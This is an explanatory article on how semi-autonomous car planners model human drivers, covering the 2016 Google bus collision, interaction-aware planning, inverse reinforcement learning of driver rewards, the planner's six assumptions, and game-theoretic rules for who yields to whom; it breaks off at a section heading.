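# Safety of semi-autonomous cars that coordinate with human drivers: driver-model assumptions, how they fail, and how planners are verified

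## Why an automated car needs a model of human drivers

An automated car uses software to plan its motion, either fully or together with a human driver. Nearly all such cars drive among people in ordinary cars, and to merge, turn across traffic or get through a busy junction, they have to estimate what those people will do next. The estimate comes from a driver model, the software's description of what a human driver will do in a given situation. The model has to cover both drivers' habits and their reactions to the automated car. When the model is wrong, the car can make a dangerous move even if every sensor and brake works as designed.

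This happened on 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, California, when a self-driving Lexus SUV that Google was testing touched the side of a city bus on El Camino Real, a wide boulevard. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), written when Waymo was still Google's car project, the car had pulled over to the right of a wide lane to prepare for a right turn. Google had added this behaviour several weeks earlier so that other traffic could pass on the left. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the car's path, and it stopped. After some vehicles had passed, it began to angle back toward the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and made contact with the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph.

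The car's sensors had detected the bus, and its software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same thing. Google thought the bus driver probably expected the car to stay put. The test driver saw the bus about three seconds before contact, according to the official accident report quoted in *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016). Nobody was hurt in the collision.

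Google then replayed the incident, and thousands of variations on it, in its simulator. It changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles. This fairly narrow repair to the driver model corrects the average for a class of vehicle, but it doesn't determine what a particular bus driver will do on a particular day. Google had put a test driver in the car to catch the software's mistakes, but the driver made the same mistake at the same moment, so the human backup gave no independent protection.

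### From sensing to steering, many times a second

Most automated cars divide driving into a sequence of stages, described in *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how these cars interact with people. Perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect and identify the objects around the car. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. The planner chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, aiming to avoid collisions and obey traffic law. Control software turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

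An error early in the chain passes to every later stage. In Mountain View, the perception stage found the bus, but the prediction stage wrongly predicted that it would slow down, and the planner produced a path that was reasonable given that prediction. Tandon and colleagues add that "end-to-end" systems, in which one learned model does the work of several stages, are beginning to challenge this design. Such a system has no separate prediction stage to inspect, but its behaviour still depends on an expectation about whether people will yield. That expectation is spread through the parameters of a neural network, which probably makes it harder to write down and check.

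Planners optimise the car's controls over a planning horizon, the stretch of future time that the calculation covers, and replan before the car has carried out the whole plan. Control engineers call this receding horizon control or model predictive control. In a typical version, described in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the planner works out the best controls for the next N time steps, the car carries out only the first of them, and the planner solves the problem again from the new situation. If each step lasts a fifth of a second and N is 25, the planner looks five seconds ahead, but the car follows only the first fifth of a second of each plan.

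Replanning repeatedly keeps the computation small enough to run on the road and lets new measurements correct old mistakes. A bus at 15 mph covers about 20 metres in three seconds, and a planner running five times a second makes fifteen new plans in that time. But replanning helps only if the prediction changes with the evidence. If the driver model keeps predicting that the bus will yield while the bus keeps coming, each new plan repeats the same error. Some manoeuvres also reach a point after which no new plan can undo them, and this matters much more at 60 mph than at 2 mph.

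### Treating people as moving obstacles

The traditional design predicts where each person will go, treats that prediction as fixed, and looks for a path that stays clear. It therefore treats a human-driven car as a moving obstacle. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) call this approach physically safe but argue against it.

A planner that assumes every other vehicle will keep its present speed and direction doesn't rely on other drivers to notice the car or make room for it. If the software in Mountain View had predicted that the bus would continue at 15 mph, the car would have waited behind the sandbags until the bus had passed. The assumption is still a model of human drivers, and it is wrong when a driver swerves or brakes hard, but the planner can allow for that by leaving a wide margin.

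Planning becomes difficult in heavy traffic. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in robots moving through crowds of people. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

Part of the cause is growing uncertainty. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, works through the case of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. Let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes how uncertain a person's position and velocity are. With no new measurements to correct it, each step of prediction changes it to

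AΣAᵀ + FWFᵀ

where A describes how the person moves from one step to the next, W is the size of the random disturbances to that motion, and F describes how those disturbances enter. Repeating the step adds new uncertainty each time, and uncertainty about speed turns into uncertainty about position. If the software knows a pedestrian's speed only to within half a metre per second either way, the stretch of ground where the pedestrian might be is one metre long after a second and five metres long after five seconds. Put a dozen people in a room and these stretches soon cover all of it.

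Better predictions of where people will walk solve the problem in sparse crowds, but Trautman shows that they cannot solve it in general. If several people walk toward a robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that predicts their paths perfectly will find no gap and send the robot all the way round them, even though they would have parted to let it through. The planner fails because it treats people's paths as independent of the robot's. People get through crowds by each adjusting a little for the others, and a planner that leaves this out will miss paths that exist.

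Trautman tested the argument in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, in 488 runs with several planners. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled cooperation and uncertainty about where each person was heading performed about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A state-of-the-art planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The result suggests that keeping clear of people is not always the safe choice. In one run, the robot took such an evasive path to make way for people that it hit a wall. It is less certain how far the finding applies to roads, because a pedestrian can step aside in half a second and a bump in a cafeteria does little harm, whereas a car needs room to stop and must mostly keep to its lane.

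Something like freezing does happen on roads, though. In a 2009 test, a Google car got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they never did, according to ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues*, citing the New York Times. By 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the project, thought its cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be", and Fortune (2015) reported that human drivers had rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor accidents. Whether caution caused those accidents is disputed. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) reports that Google rejected the idea, but that its engineers were already programming the cars to inch forward at four-way stops to signal that they would go next.

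Recent incidents show that a stopped automated car can also cause harm. Tandon and colleagues list robotaxis that repeatedly made unplanned stops in San Francisco traffic lanes, blocking buses and streetcars, and a 2026 incident in Austin in which a stopped automated car reportedly obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a shooting. Many of these stops happened because fallback rules halt the car when it cannot continue safely, and some because of bad weather or system failures, so they are not all cases of Trautman and Krause's problem.

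### Counting on people to respond

An interaction-aware planner accounts for how its own actions change what human drivers do. It predicts where the driver in the next lane will be in three seconds if the automated car moves over now, and where that driver will be if it waits. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced a calculation that includes the driver's predicted reaction in the car's own optimisation. In one lane-change scene from the paper, a planner that treats the human-driven car as a moving obstacle merges behind it, while the interaction-aware planner merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake.

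Expecting other drivers to respond helps in dense traffic, where a gap that no driver would leave unprompted may open once a car signals and edges across. It may also make the car easier for others to understand. Sadigh tested the approach on ten licensed drivers in a simple driving simulator, and they did slow down when the planner moved the car in front of them, though not exactly as the model predicted. Later research has continued in this direction. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, still describe predicting first and planning second as the conventional method, and object that it cannot account for how other drivers respond. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, report better safety and efficiency than predict-then-plan methods. However, they tested in simulation,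 where the benefit of expecting people to respond depends on how realistically the simulated traffic responds.

The price is that a wrong driver model can now cause a collision directly. Suppose a planner is choosing between pulling out and waiting. Waiting costs W, a short delay. Pulling out costs nothing if the other driver yields, and C, the cost of a collision, if the driver does not. Write p for the probability that the driver yields. Pulling out then has the lower expected cost only when

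(1 − p) × C < W

If a collision is ten thousand times as bad as the delay, the planner should go only when fewer than 1 driver in 10,000 would fail to yield. Now imagine that the driver model puts the figure at 1 in 20,000 and the truth is 1 in 500. The car pulls out, at twenty times the expected cost of waiting, and ordinary testing may not reveal the error for a long time because 499 drivers in every 500 do yield. (The numbers are invented, and a real planner can often brake when the gap fails to open, but the sensitivity to small errors in p is real.)

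Sadigh acknowledges this weakness. The human model in her thesis is meant for everyday driving, and she writes that it would not work well in adversarial situations. She also names a stronger emphasis on safety as a condition for using the method on the road. The 2016 bus collision is another example of the weakness. Whatever the internal design of Google's software, it moved the car into the lane based on a predicted response that never came.

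Both designs therefore need a model of human drivers. Moving-obstacle planning assumes less about other drivers, but the car gets stuck in blocked lanes and misses gaps it could have used. Interaction-aware planning can get through traffic that would stop a moving-obstacle planner, but only if people behave roughly as predicted, so a good part of its safety case has to address how people behave.

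### The driver outside and the driver inside

Those people include the one in the car's own driving seat. The usual terms for how much that person still does come from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the human supervises throughout. At Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving. Level 3 still requires a human who is ready to take over on request, Level 4 requires no human backup within the conditions the system was built for, and Level 5 has no such limits. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the 2021 revision was partly meant to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous.

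"Semi-autonomous" is less precise than any of these. Here it means the car shares the driving task with a person in the car who supervises, assists or takes over. This covers Levels 1 to 3, as well as the Google test car as Google operated it that day, with an employee ready to grab the wheel.

A semi-autonomous car therefore has to predict two kinds of driver. The planner infers almost everything about the driver of another car from that car's movements. It can influence this driver by edging forward or hanging back, but it cannot give instructions or determine whether the driver has seen the automated car. The semi-autonomous car's own driver is easier to observe and alert, and can also override the software. Sadigh gives the examples of a lane-keeping system that brings a distracted driver's car back into its lane and a highway system that asks the driver to take control as the highway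 ends. The safety of the highway system depends on a prediction that the driver will be awake, attentive and quick enough to take over.

Anyone who builds such a planner, or decides whether it is safe, must first state what it assumes about both of these people, specifically enough that the assumptions could be shown to be wrong. They must then work out how each assumption could fail and what the car would do as a result. Next, they must check the planner itself by searching for behaviour that defeats it, by proof where possible, and by simulation and road data. Finally, they must judge how strong that evidence is, since every one of these checks also rests on assumptions about human drivers.

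## Building the driver model into the planner and listing its assumptions

A planner's assumptions about drivers are easiest to list when its designers wrote out the driver model in full. Sadigh and colleagues did this for the interaction-aware planner they introduced in 2016 and extended in 2018. Its driver model is a handful of equations, and Dorsa Sadigh's 2017 thesis explains why the group chose them and where she expected them to fail. The design is ten years old, but newer planners that replace the equations with a neural network still make assumptions, stated or not, about everything the equations specify.

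### Two cars in one calculation

The planner describes the road at a given moment by a state x, which contains the position, heading and speed of both cars. During each time step the automated car applies controls a (steering and acceleration) and the human driver applies controls h. Together these produce the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), h(t))

The function f describes the cars' joint dynamics. In Sadigh's simulator, each car is a moving point. Its heading changes at a rate equal to its speed times the steering input, and its speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration input minus a friction term. f is deterministic, so the same controls from the same state always lead to the same result. Sadigh considers this reasonable for short encounters.

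The automated car has a reward function that scores each step on things like avoiding collisions, staying on the road and getting closer to its goal. R_A is the total score over the planning horizon. Since a collision depends on what both cars do, R_A depends on h as well as a, and the planner can't score its own plan without predicting the human's.

In principle, the planner could use game theory to predict what the human will do, treating the car and the human as players who each have a reward function hidden from the other and who each take the other into account when choosing an action. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), Anca Dragan, a roboticist and co-author of the planner, gives three reasons for not solving this game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, the game will have many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither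 side gains by changing only its own, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which one the human has in mind. Third, people don't make everyday decisions by solving games.

The group therefore assumed something simpler. The driver takes the automated car's plan as fixed and picks the controls that maximise the driver's own reward, R_H. This is the driver's best response:

h*(x, a) = the h that maximises R_H(x, a, h)

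The automated car then chooses its plan with that response already filled in:

a* = the a that maximises R_A(x, a, h*(x, a))

The planner now solves one optimisation inside another. For each plan it considers, such as moving into the next lane, it first computes what the driver in that lane would do to maximise R_H, which might be to brake. It then scores the plan assuming the driver does exactly that.

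Control engineers call such a system underactuated because the planner directly commands only part of it, the automated car's wheels and pedals. It can affect the human-driven car only through the driver's predicted response.

### Making the calculation fast enough

Trying out every plan is impossible, so the planner starts from one plan and improves it by following the slope of R_A. That slope has two parts:

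dR_A/da = ∂R_A/∂a + (∂R_A/∂h) × (dh*/da)

The term ∂R_A/∂a is the direct effect on R_A of changing the car's plan while the human's actions stay the same. The product that follows it is the indirect effect, through the human's response to the changed plan. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles leaves this product out.

The hardest quantity to compute is dh*/da, the change in the driver's best response when the car's plan changes slightly, because h* is itself the result of an optimisation. With a horizon of 25 steps and two controls per step, the car's plan has 50 numbers. Computing dh*/da once by changing each number slightly and recalculating the driver's response would mean solving the driver's problem 50 more times.

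Sadigh avoids this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, R_H is at a peak, so its slope with respect to h is zero. If the car's plan changes a little and the driver adjusts, the slope at the new best response must also be zero. Differentiating that condition gives

dh*/da = −(∂²R_H/∂h²)⁻¹ × (∂²R_H/∂h∂a)

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the formula for R_H, so the planner solves the driver's problem once for each plan it considers and gets the slope by algebra. It passes the slope to L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that needs fewer steps because it estimates the curvature as it goes. Sadigh describes the resulting speed as close to real time.

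A small invented example shows what the formula does. Let a be how many metres the car moves into the driver's lane and h how many metres per second the driver slows down, and suppose that

R_H = −h² − (2a − h)²

The first term penalises losing speed. The second penalises any departure from slowing by 2 m/s for every metre of intrusion. The second derivatives are −4 and 4, so dh*/da = 1, and the planner predicts that each extra metre will slow the driver by 1 m/s. If the driver actually cares three times as much about speed, the first term should be −3h². The derivatives are then −8 and 4, and each extra metre slows the driver by 0.5 m/s. An error in the weight therefore makes the planner mispredict how much the driver will yield.

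The formula has two limits that matter for safety. It assumes a smooth reward and no hard bounds on the controls, so it doesn't cover a driver who is already braking as hard as possible. It also describes only small changes around one peak of the reward. A driver facing a merging car often has two good options, to brake or to speed up and close the gap, and a search that follows the slope from one may never reach the other. Sadigh says the planner optimises locally, and Dragan says poor local optima are an unsolved problem for planners with richer models of people.

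### Learning the driver's reward from recordings

So far R_H has been a given. The group estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recordings of what a person did to a reward function that would explain it. They assumed that the driver's reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

r_H = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅

The designers chose the features φ by hand, and the data supply the weights w. Sadigh uses five:

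- Road edge: c₁ × exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the boundary of the road and the constants set the height and width of the curve.
- Lane position: a curve of the same shape, based on the distance to the middle of the lane.
- Speed: (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit.
- Heading: how well the car's direction matches the direction of the road.
- Distance to the other car: a bell-shaped hill centred on the automated car and stretched along its heading, so that being close in front or behind counts for more than being equally close at the side.

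Nobody drives perfectly according to any formula, so the learning method has to allow for noise. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does so by making better sequences of controls exponentially more likely:

P(h | x, a, w) = exp(R_H(x, a, h)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, a, h′)) dh′

The denominator adds up the same quantity over every sequence h′ the driver could have chosen, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The method then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The denominator stops it from making all the weights enormous. A larger reward for speed raises the score of the recorded drive, but also raises the scores of all the faster drives the person could have taken and didn't. If the integral is exact, the average of each feature under the best-fit model equals its average in the recordings. Of the many distributions with that property, the maximum-entropy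 one adds the least further structure.

The integral runs over all possible control sequences, far too many to enumerate. Sadigh used a version of the method for continuous controls that only requires the recorded driving to be locally optimal, meaning better than slight variations of it. A driver who brakes smoothly behind a slow car provides a usable example even if overtaking would have scored higher.

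The recordings came from a single driver in the simulator, surrounded by several automated cars that followed precomputed routes. Sadigh reports that the resulting model was good enough for the planner to influence other people as intended. But because the automated cars never reacted to the driver, the driver was right to treat their motion as fixed. A person who might hold position on a real road to make another car back off had no reason to try it in the simulator, so recordings like these can't show how often drivers do it.

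### How reliably the driver picks the best action

The learning formula describes an approximately rational driver, who chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when β is large the driver almost always takes the action with the highest reward.

With two options, yielding and not yielding, only the difference in reward counts. If yielding is worth D units more, then

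P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D))

The probabilities below follow from this formula, with the rate of failure in brackets.

| β | Yielding worth 1 unit more | Yielding worth 2 units more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 (1 driver in 4 fails to yield) | 0.88 (1 in 8) |
| 3 | 0.95 (1 in 21) | 0.998 (1 in 404) |
| 5 | 0.993 (1 in 150) | 0.99995 (1 in 22,000) |

In the earlier case, a planner should pull out only if fewer than 1 driver in 10,000 would fail to yield. If yielding is worth 2 units more to the driver than not yielding, a planner with β = 5 pulls out and one with β = 3 waits, even though both have the same sensors, features and estimate of the driver's preferences. If the true value is β = 3 and the planner uses 5, the car pulls out when the probability that the driver fails to yield is about 25 times the limit.

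β doesn't appear in the equations of Sadigh's thesis. Only the product of β and the reward affects the probabilities, so doubling β is the same as doubling every weight, and the fit can absorb β into the weights. An engineer who reviews the planner won't find a parameter labelled "rationality" to question. Its value depends on how consistently the recorded person drove, and a calm session in a simulator could easily suggest a more consistent driver than a wet Friday evening would.

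The learning stage treats the driver as noisy, but the planning stage treats the driver as perfectly rational, as if β were infinite, because h* is by definition the single best response. The planner therefore assumes the driver will yield whenever yielding has the higher reward, even if the learned model gives only a 73% chance of it. Replanning can reduce the effect of this error if the car detects it in time, and the collision term in R_A tends to keep some distance, but neither represents the 27% chance that the driver won't yield.

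### What the planner did, and how ten people responded

In the best-known results, the car behaved in ways that nobody had programmed directly. In each test, the designers added a term to the car's reward for an effect on the human driver and used optimisation to determine how the car would produce that effect.

To make the car slow a driver down, the researchers subtracted the square of the human's speed from the car's reward. The planner moved the car in front of the human, because the model predicted that the human would brake. To make the driver change lanes, they added a reward for the human's sideways position, and the planner placed the car across two lanes so that the human went round it. At a junction, they added a reward for the human going first. The planner made the car back up slightly, which, as Dragan explains, makes it safer for the other driver to proceed and in effect works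 as a signal. The equations contain no term for signalling, but reversing comes out of the optimisation because it lowers the penalty that the driver's own collision term puts on going ahead.

According to Sadigh and colleagues, the planner also merges in front of the driver without the added term when doing so helps the car reach its goal faster. The driver's braking is then a side effect of planning for progress, and most such merges on a real road would happen this way.

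The ten licensed drivers in Sadigh's user study (eight men and two women) had at least two years' experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only goals such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental conditions, the reward also included the term for influencing the driver.

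All the measured effects went in the predicted direction. Participants' squared speed was significantly lower when the planner was set to slow them (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). Their sideways position shifted left or right, in the direction the planner was set to move them (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). At the junction, significantly more of them crossed first when the planner was set to let them through (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

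These statistics are strong evidence that the planner can influence people in a simulator, but they come from many measurements of only ten people, so they are much weaker evidence of how drivers in general vary. The study's hypothesis was also about influence, so a driver who brakes later than predicted still supports it if the average speed falls, even though late braking is the safety concern. In later experiments with the same kind of planner, Sadigh found that a reward that trades safety against progress sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the human's and led to collisions. This can happen because collision avoidance is one term in a sum, and a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh it.

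Simulator studies have since become more realistic. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car whose responses at ambiguous junctions came from data on how human drivers yield to each other. In a virtual-reality driving simulator, people had more positive experiences with this car than with one that always yielded or one that never did. This is good evidence that drivers like a car that responds in familiar ways, but like the 2016 study, it doesn't show how often dangerous responses occur.

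### The six assumptions

The equations, the training data and the tests together commit the planner to six claims about the driver:

- Goals: the chosen features capture what the driver wants.
- Rationality: the driver nearly maximises the reward built from those features.
- Awareness: the driver sees the automated car and foresees its plan.
- Response: the driver takes that plan as fixed and makes the best response to it.
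- Stability: the driver resembles the training data and stays the same.
- Isolation: there is one driver and one automated car, and the planner observes everything relevant.

The reasons for the goals assumption are mostly practical. Five features need only five weights, which can be estimated from a modest amount of driving, and simple formulas have the second derivatives that the slope calculation needs. Sadigh acknowledges that the features are simple but argues that they were sufficient for her tests. She also notes that a learned reward depends strongly on the situations in the training data. None of the five features represents a destination, so the model cannot distinguish a driver who must reach an exit in 200 metres, and will not let anyone in before it, from any other driver. Other omissions are less obvious and show up only in data. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) fitted maximum-entropy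 rewards to human lane changes and found that adding a feature for how unpredictable the surrounding cars were improved the fit to test data, which suggests that drivers respond to more than distances and speeds.

Assuming rationality lets the planner predict a driver's actions from a learned reward, which would be useless if people's choices had no systematic relation to what they want. Assuming perfect rationality at the planning stage also saves a great deal of computation, because the planner considers one response to each plan instead of a whole distribution. Sadigh lists using probabilistic predictions, instead of the most probable human action, among the important next steps. Dragan's own work on robots that hand objects to people gives a reason to doubt even approximate rationality. Her group modelled people as short-sighted, taking a mug in whatever way is comfortable now even if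 they then have to change their grip to put it down. A driver who changes lanes to gain one car's length and then has to brake is making the same kind of choice.

Sadigh first made a weaker assumption about awareness, that the driver watches what the automated car has done so far and extrapolates. She then replaced the extrapolation with the car's actual plan, on the grounds that the two should be close over a short horizon. This removes any need to model what the driver has seen or believes, but it gives the modelled driver foresight that no real driver has. If the plan is to begin a merge one second from now, the modelled driver can start braking immediately, before the car has moved sideways. Dragan acknowledges that these models give the person access to the car's planned trajectory. Sadigh's justification is also in tension with her statement that the planner would need a longer horizon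 for use on the road, because a driver can foresee less as the horizon grows.

A distracted driver breaks the assumption more completely. At 60 mph, someone who looks at a phone for two seconds covers about 54 metres without responding to anything. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), the car gives up the merge if it senses that the driver is distracted, so the safety of the merge depends on detecting distraction. Other designs estimate a probability instead. For junctions with blocked views, The Robot Report describes a model from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute that uses the number of road segments an approaching driver has already passed through to estimate the chance that the driver has seen the car.

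The response assumption turns an intractable game into two optimisations, one inside the other. The automated car is the leader, which commits to a plan, and the human is the follower, who adapts to it. Sadigh recognises that real drivers may also try to influence the car. A driver need not be adversarial to do so. Someone who has learned that automated cars always brake has a good reason to speed up and close the gap, treating the car as the follower. Other planners use a different leader, or none.

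Assuming stability lets the group do all the learning before the car sets off and treat the result as fact while it drives. Sadigh writes that this relies heavily on treating all humans as having one constant set of reward parameters. She objects that some drivers are more aggressive than the learned model and would not brake when the car merges in front of them, and that the same person drives differently when distracted by a phone. The ten participants responded roughly as a model of one other person predicted, which is mildly encouraging, but they were all sober, attentive and aware of being in an experiment. The group's next step was to estimate each driver's parameters during the encounter.

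The model keeps the problem small by treating the two cars as if they were alone on the road. The collision feature measures the distance between them, and the planner assumes it can fully observe the physical state of both. Sadigh calls the restriction to a single human driver an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator and the differences between drivers. Adding more cars takes more computation, and it also isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several people are reacting to the automated car and to each other. For example, if a lorry is close behind the human driver, braking to let the automated car in risks a collision from the rear. Holding speed may be the sensible choice, but the model predicts braking because it doesn't include the lorry.

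When a driver fails to yield, it is often hard to tell which assumption was wrong. The driver may have wanted something else, made a mistake, not seen the automated car, expected it to give way, been more aggressive than other drivers, or had a lorry behind, and each case needs a different fix. Google's explanation of the 2016 bus collision pointed to a failure of awareness, but its fix singled out large vehicles. That corrected the stability assumption instead, by allowing for bus drivers to behave differently from other drivers. A driver of a small car who expects the automated car to stay put can still cause the same kind of collision.

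## Choosing who is assumed to respond to whom

The planner described so far assigns fixed roles, with the automated car committing to a plan and the human making the best response to it. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this reverses the older design, in which the car does all the adapting. Real drivers both commit to plans and adapt to each other. Designers can describe who adapts to whom in at least five other ways, and two drivers with the same preferences can merge safely under one description and collide under another.

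### One merge, two equilibria

Suppose the automated car can either merge into a lane where a human driver is approaching or wait, and the driver can either yield or hold speed. In the invented scores below, each second of delay counts as −1 and a collision as −100. The car's score is listed first.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 0, −2 | −100, −100 |
| Car waits | −5, −3 | −4, 0 |

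A pair of actions (a*, h*) is a Nash equilibrium, the standard kind of equilibrium in game theory, if both of these hold:

R_A(a*, h*) ≥ R_A(a, h*) for every a

R_H(a*, h*) ≥ R_H(a*, h) for every h

The car merging and the driver yielding is an equilibrium, because the car would lose 5 points by waiting instead and the driver would lose 98 by holding speed. The car waiting and the driver holding speed is also an equilibrium, because the car would lose 96 points by merging and the driver would lose 3 by yielding. In each of the other two combinations, either side would gain by switching.

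The car does better in the first equilibrium and the driver does better in the second, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other. A planner that has computed the first equilibrium merges. A driver who has the second in mind holds speed. Each has chosen an action that belongs to an equilibrium, and they collide. If their expectations are the other way round, both hang back and then face the same problem again. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random. The car merges with probability 3/101, the driver holds speed with probability 5/101, and they crash in about 1 encounter in 680.)

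Choosing a leader selects one of the equilibria. If the car leads, it merges, because its predicted payoff is 0 for merging and −4 for waiting. A driver who leads holds speed for a predicted payoff of 0, since yielding would give −2. If both act as leader, they crash.

### Five rules, and the driver each one gets wrong

Planners that assume simultaneous play look for a Nash equilibrium directly, which suits encounters where nobody has clearly moved first. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, describes a three-lane highway planner in both Nash and leader–follower form, and notes that the leader–follower form typically needs one optimisation nested inside another. Nash planners can also require heavy computation. *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a popular solver does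 work proportional to N³n³ in each iteration, where N is the number of cars and n is the number of quantities in their joint state. Doubling the number of cars also doubles n, so the work rises 64-fold. Such solvers usually find one equilibrium near their starting guess. A planner that has computed only that equilibrium will mispredict a driver who is acting on a different one, and it cannot detect that another exists.

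Level-k models limit how deeply drivers reason. A level-0 driver ignores what other drivers want, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver responds to level-1 drivers, and so on. In the noisy version that Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, adapted to driving, a level-1 driver chooses action h with probability

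P(h) ∝ exp(β × R_H(h, a₀))

where a₀ is what a level-0 driver in the other car would do. This is cheap, since each level adds one round of responses and nobody has to search for an equilibrium. But take a cautious level-0 driver, who chooses the action with the least bad worst case. In the merge above, that driver yields, so a level-1 car merges. A level-1 human reasons in the same way that the car will wait, and holds speed. The planner therefore fails against a driver who thinks exactly as deeply as it does.

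Sarkar and Czarnecki also checked which rule real drivers follow. They filmed a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, with a drone, recorded 3,649 vehicles, and fitted 25 models to the decisions of drivers turning left or right. The best fit overall was a Nash model with errors, in which the probability that a driver departs from equilibrium falls exponentially with how much worse off the departure would leave that driver. The best versions assumed that drivers consider the extremes of what others might do. When the models assumed that drivers consider only one typical trajectory for each other car, the Nash model predicted worse than all the others.

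The fit also varied more between situations than between models. An optimistic level-0 model did better on average for drivers on aggressive trajectories. This is a fairly strong argument against using one driver model everywhere, although the data come from a single intersection at midday and the researchers set the reward weights by hand.

Another option is to infer the roles during the encounter. In the model that He, Dong and Li (2025) present in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, a follower picks the action with the best worst case, and a leader assumes the other driver is a follower. The planner keeps a probability for each role and updates it as the human moves:

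P(role | all observations) ∝ P(latest observation | role) × P(role | earlier observations)

If the human is initially considered equally likely to be leading or following, and their latest movement is four times as likely from a leader as from a follower, the probability that they are leading rises to 80%. He and colleagues note that both drivers may be leaders at once, which is the case that ends in a collision in the table. Their planner also predicts that the human may change roles after seeing what the car does, so the car can try to persuade the human to give way. The planner has to predict four branches (two possible roles now and two later), and every further point at which the human might switch would double that number. It misjudges a driver who has already made up their mind, because each time it replans, it assumes the human thinks the car is equally likely to be leading or following,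 even if the human has just watched the car hesitate for three seconds.

The hierarchical planner of Fisac and colleagues keeps the car as leader, but only one step at a time. The human responds to the car's current action, without seeing the rest of its plan, and both look ahead to what the other may do next. Solving this game with realistic car physics is too slow, so the planner solves a simplified version covering five seconds and uses detailed physics only for the next half second. The detailed stage maximises

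(sum of r_A over the next half second) + V_A(s)

where V_A(s) is the value to the car of the simplified game from the state s in which the half second ends. To compute V_A, the group reduced the two cars' eight-dimensional state to three numbers and filled in a grid of about 74,000 points. Letting the human change lanes too took about 227,000 points, even on a coarser grid. They did this in advance, for two cars only, because the work grows exponentially with the number of cars.

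In simulation, the car had to merge from a starting position behind the human. A short-horizon planner overtook but never merged, while the hierarchical planner merged in front. The group then added back the term from Sadigh's design that relies on the human responding to each small change in the car's plan. The car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and hit the human's car. The simulated human could foresee only half a second of the car's motion, but the test isolates the pure-follower assumption well. The hierarchical planner's simplified game assumes that the human drives at close to 30 m/s, so the planner may misjudge someone going much slower.

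A longer horizon doesn't always help either. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, derived an upper bound on how much a planner loses when the human is short-sighted and makes mistakes. Looking further ahead makes the planner less dependent on a rough estimate of long-term value, like V_A, but errors in predicting the human accumulate with every step. In their calculations, the bound fell at first as the horizon lengthened, then rose.

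All these rules can use a reward that covers only the driver's own interests. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to others:

U_H = cos φ × R_H + sin φ × R_A

A driver with φ = 0 is selfish, one with φ = 45° weighs the car's interests equally with their own, and one with a negative angle will accept some loss to hold the car back. If the driver in the merge above moves first, yielding delays the driver by 2 seconds and holding speed delays the car by 4, so the driver yields when φ is above about 27°. The angle adds only one parameter per driver, but the model still needs a rule for who responds to whom, and Schwarting and colleagues used a Nash equilibrium. The model is wrong for a driver who lets people in but refuses to let automated cars in, since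 no single φ describes both habits.

### Predictors that take the car's plan as an input

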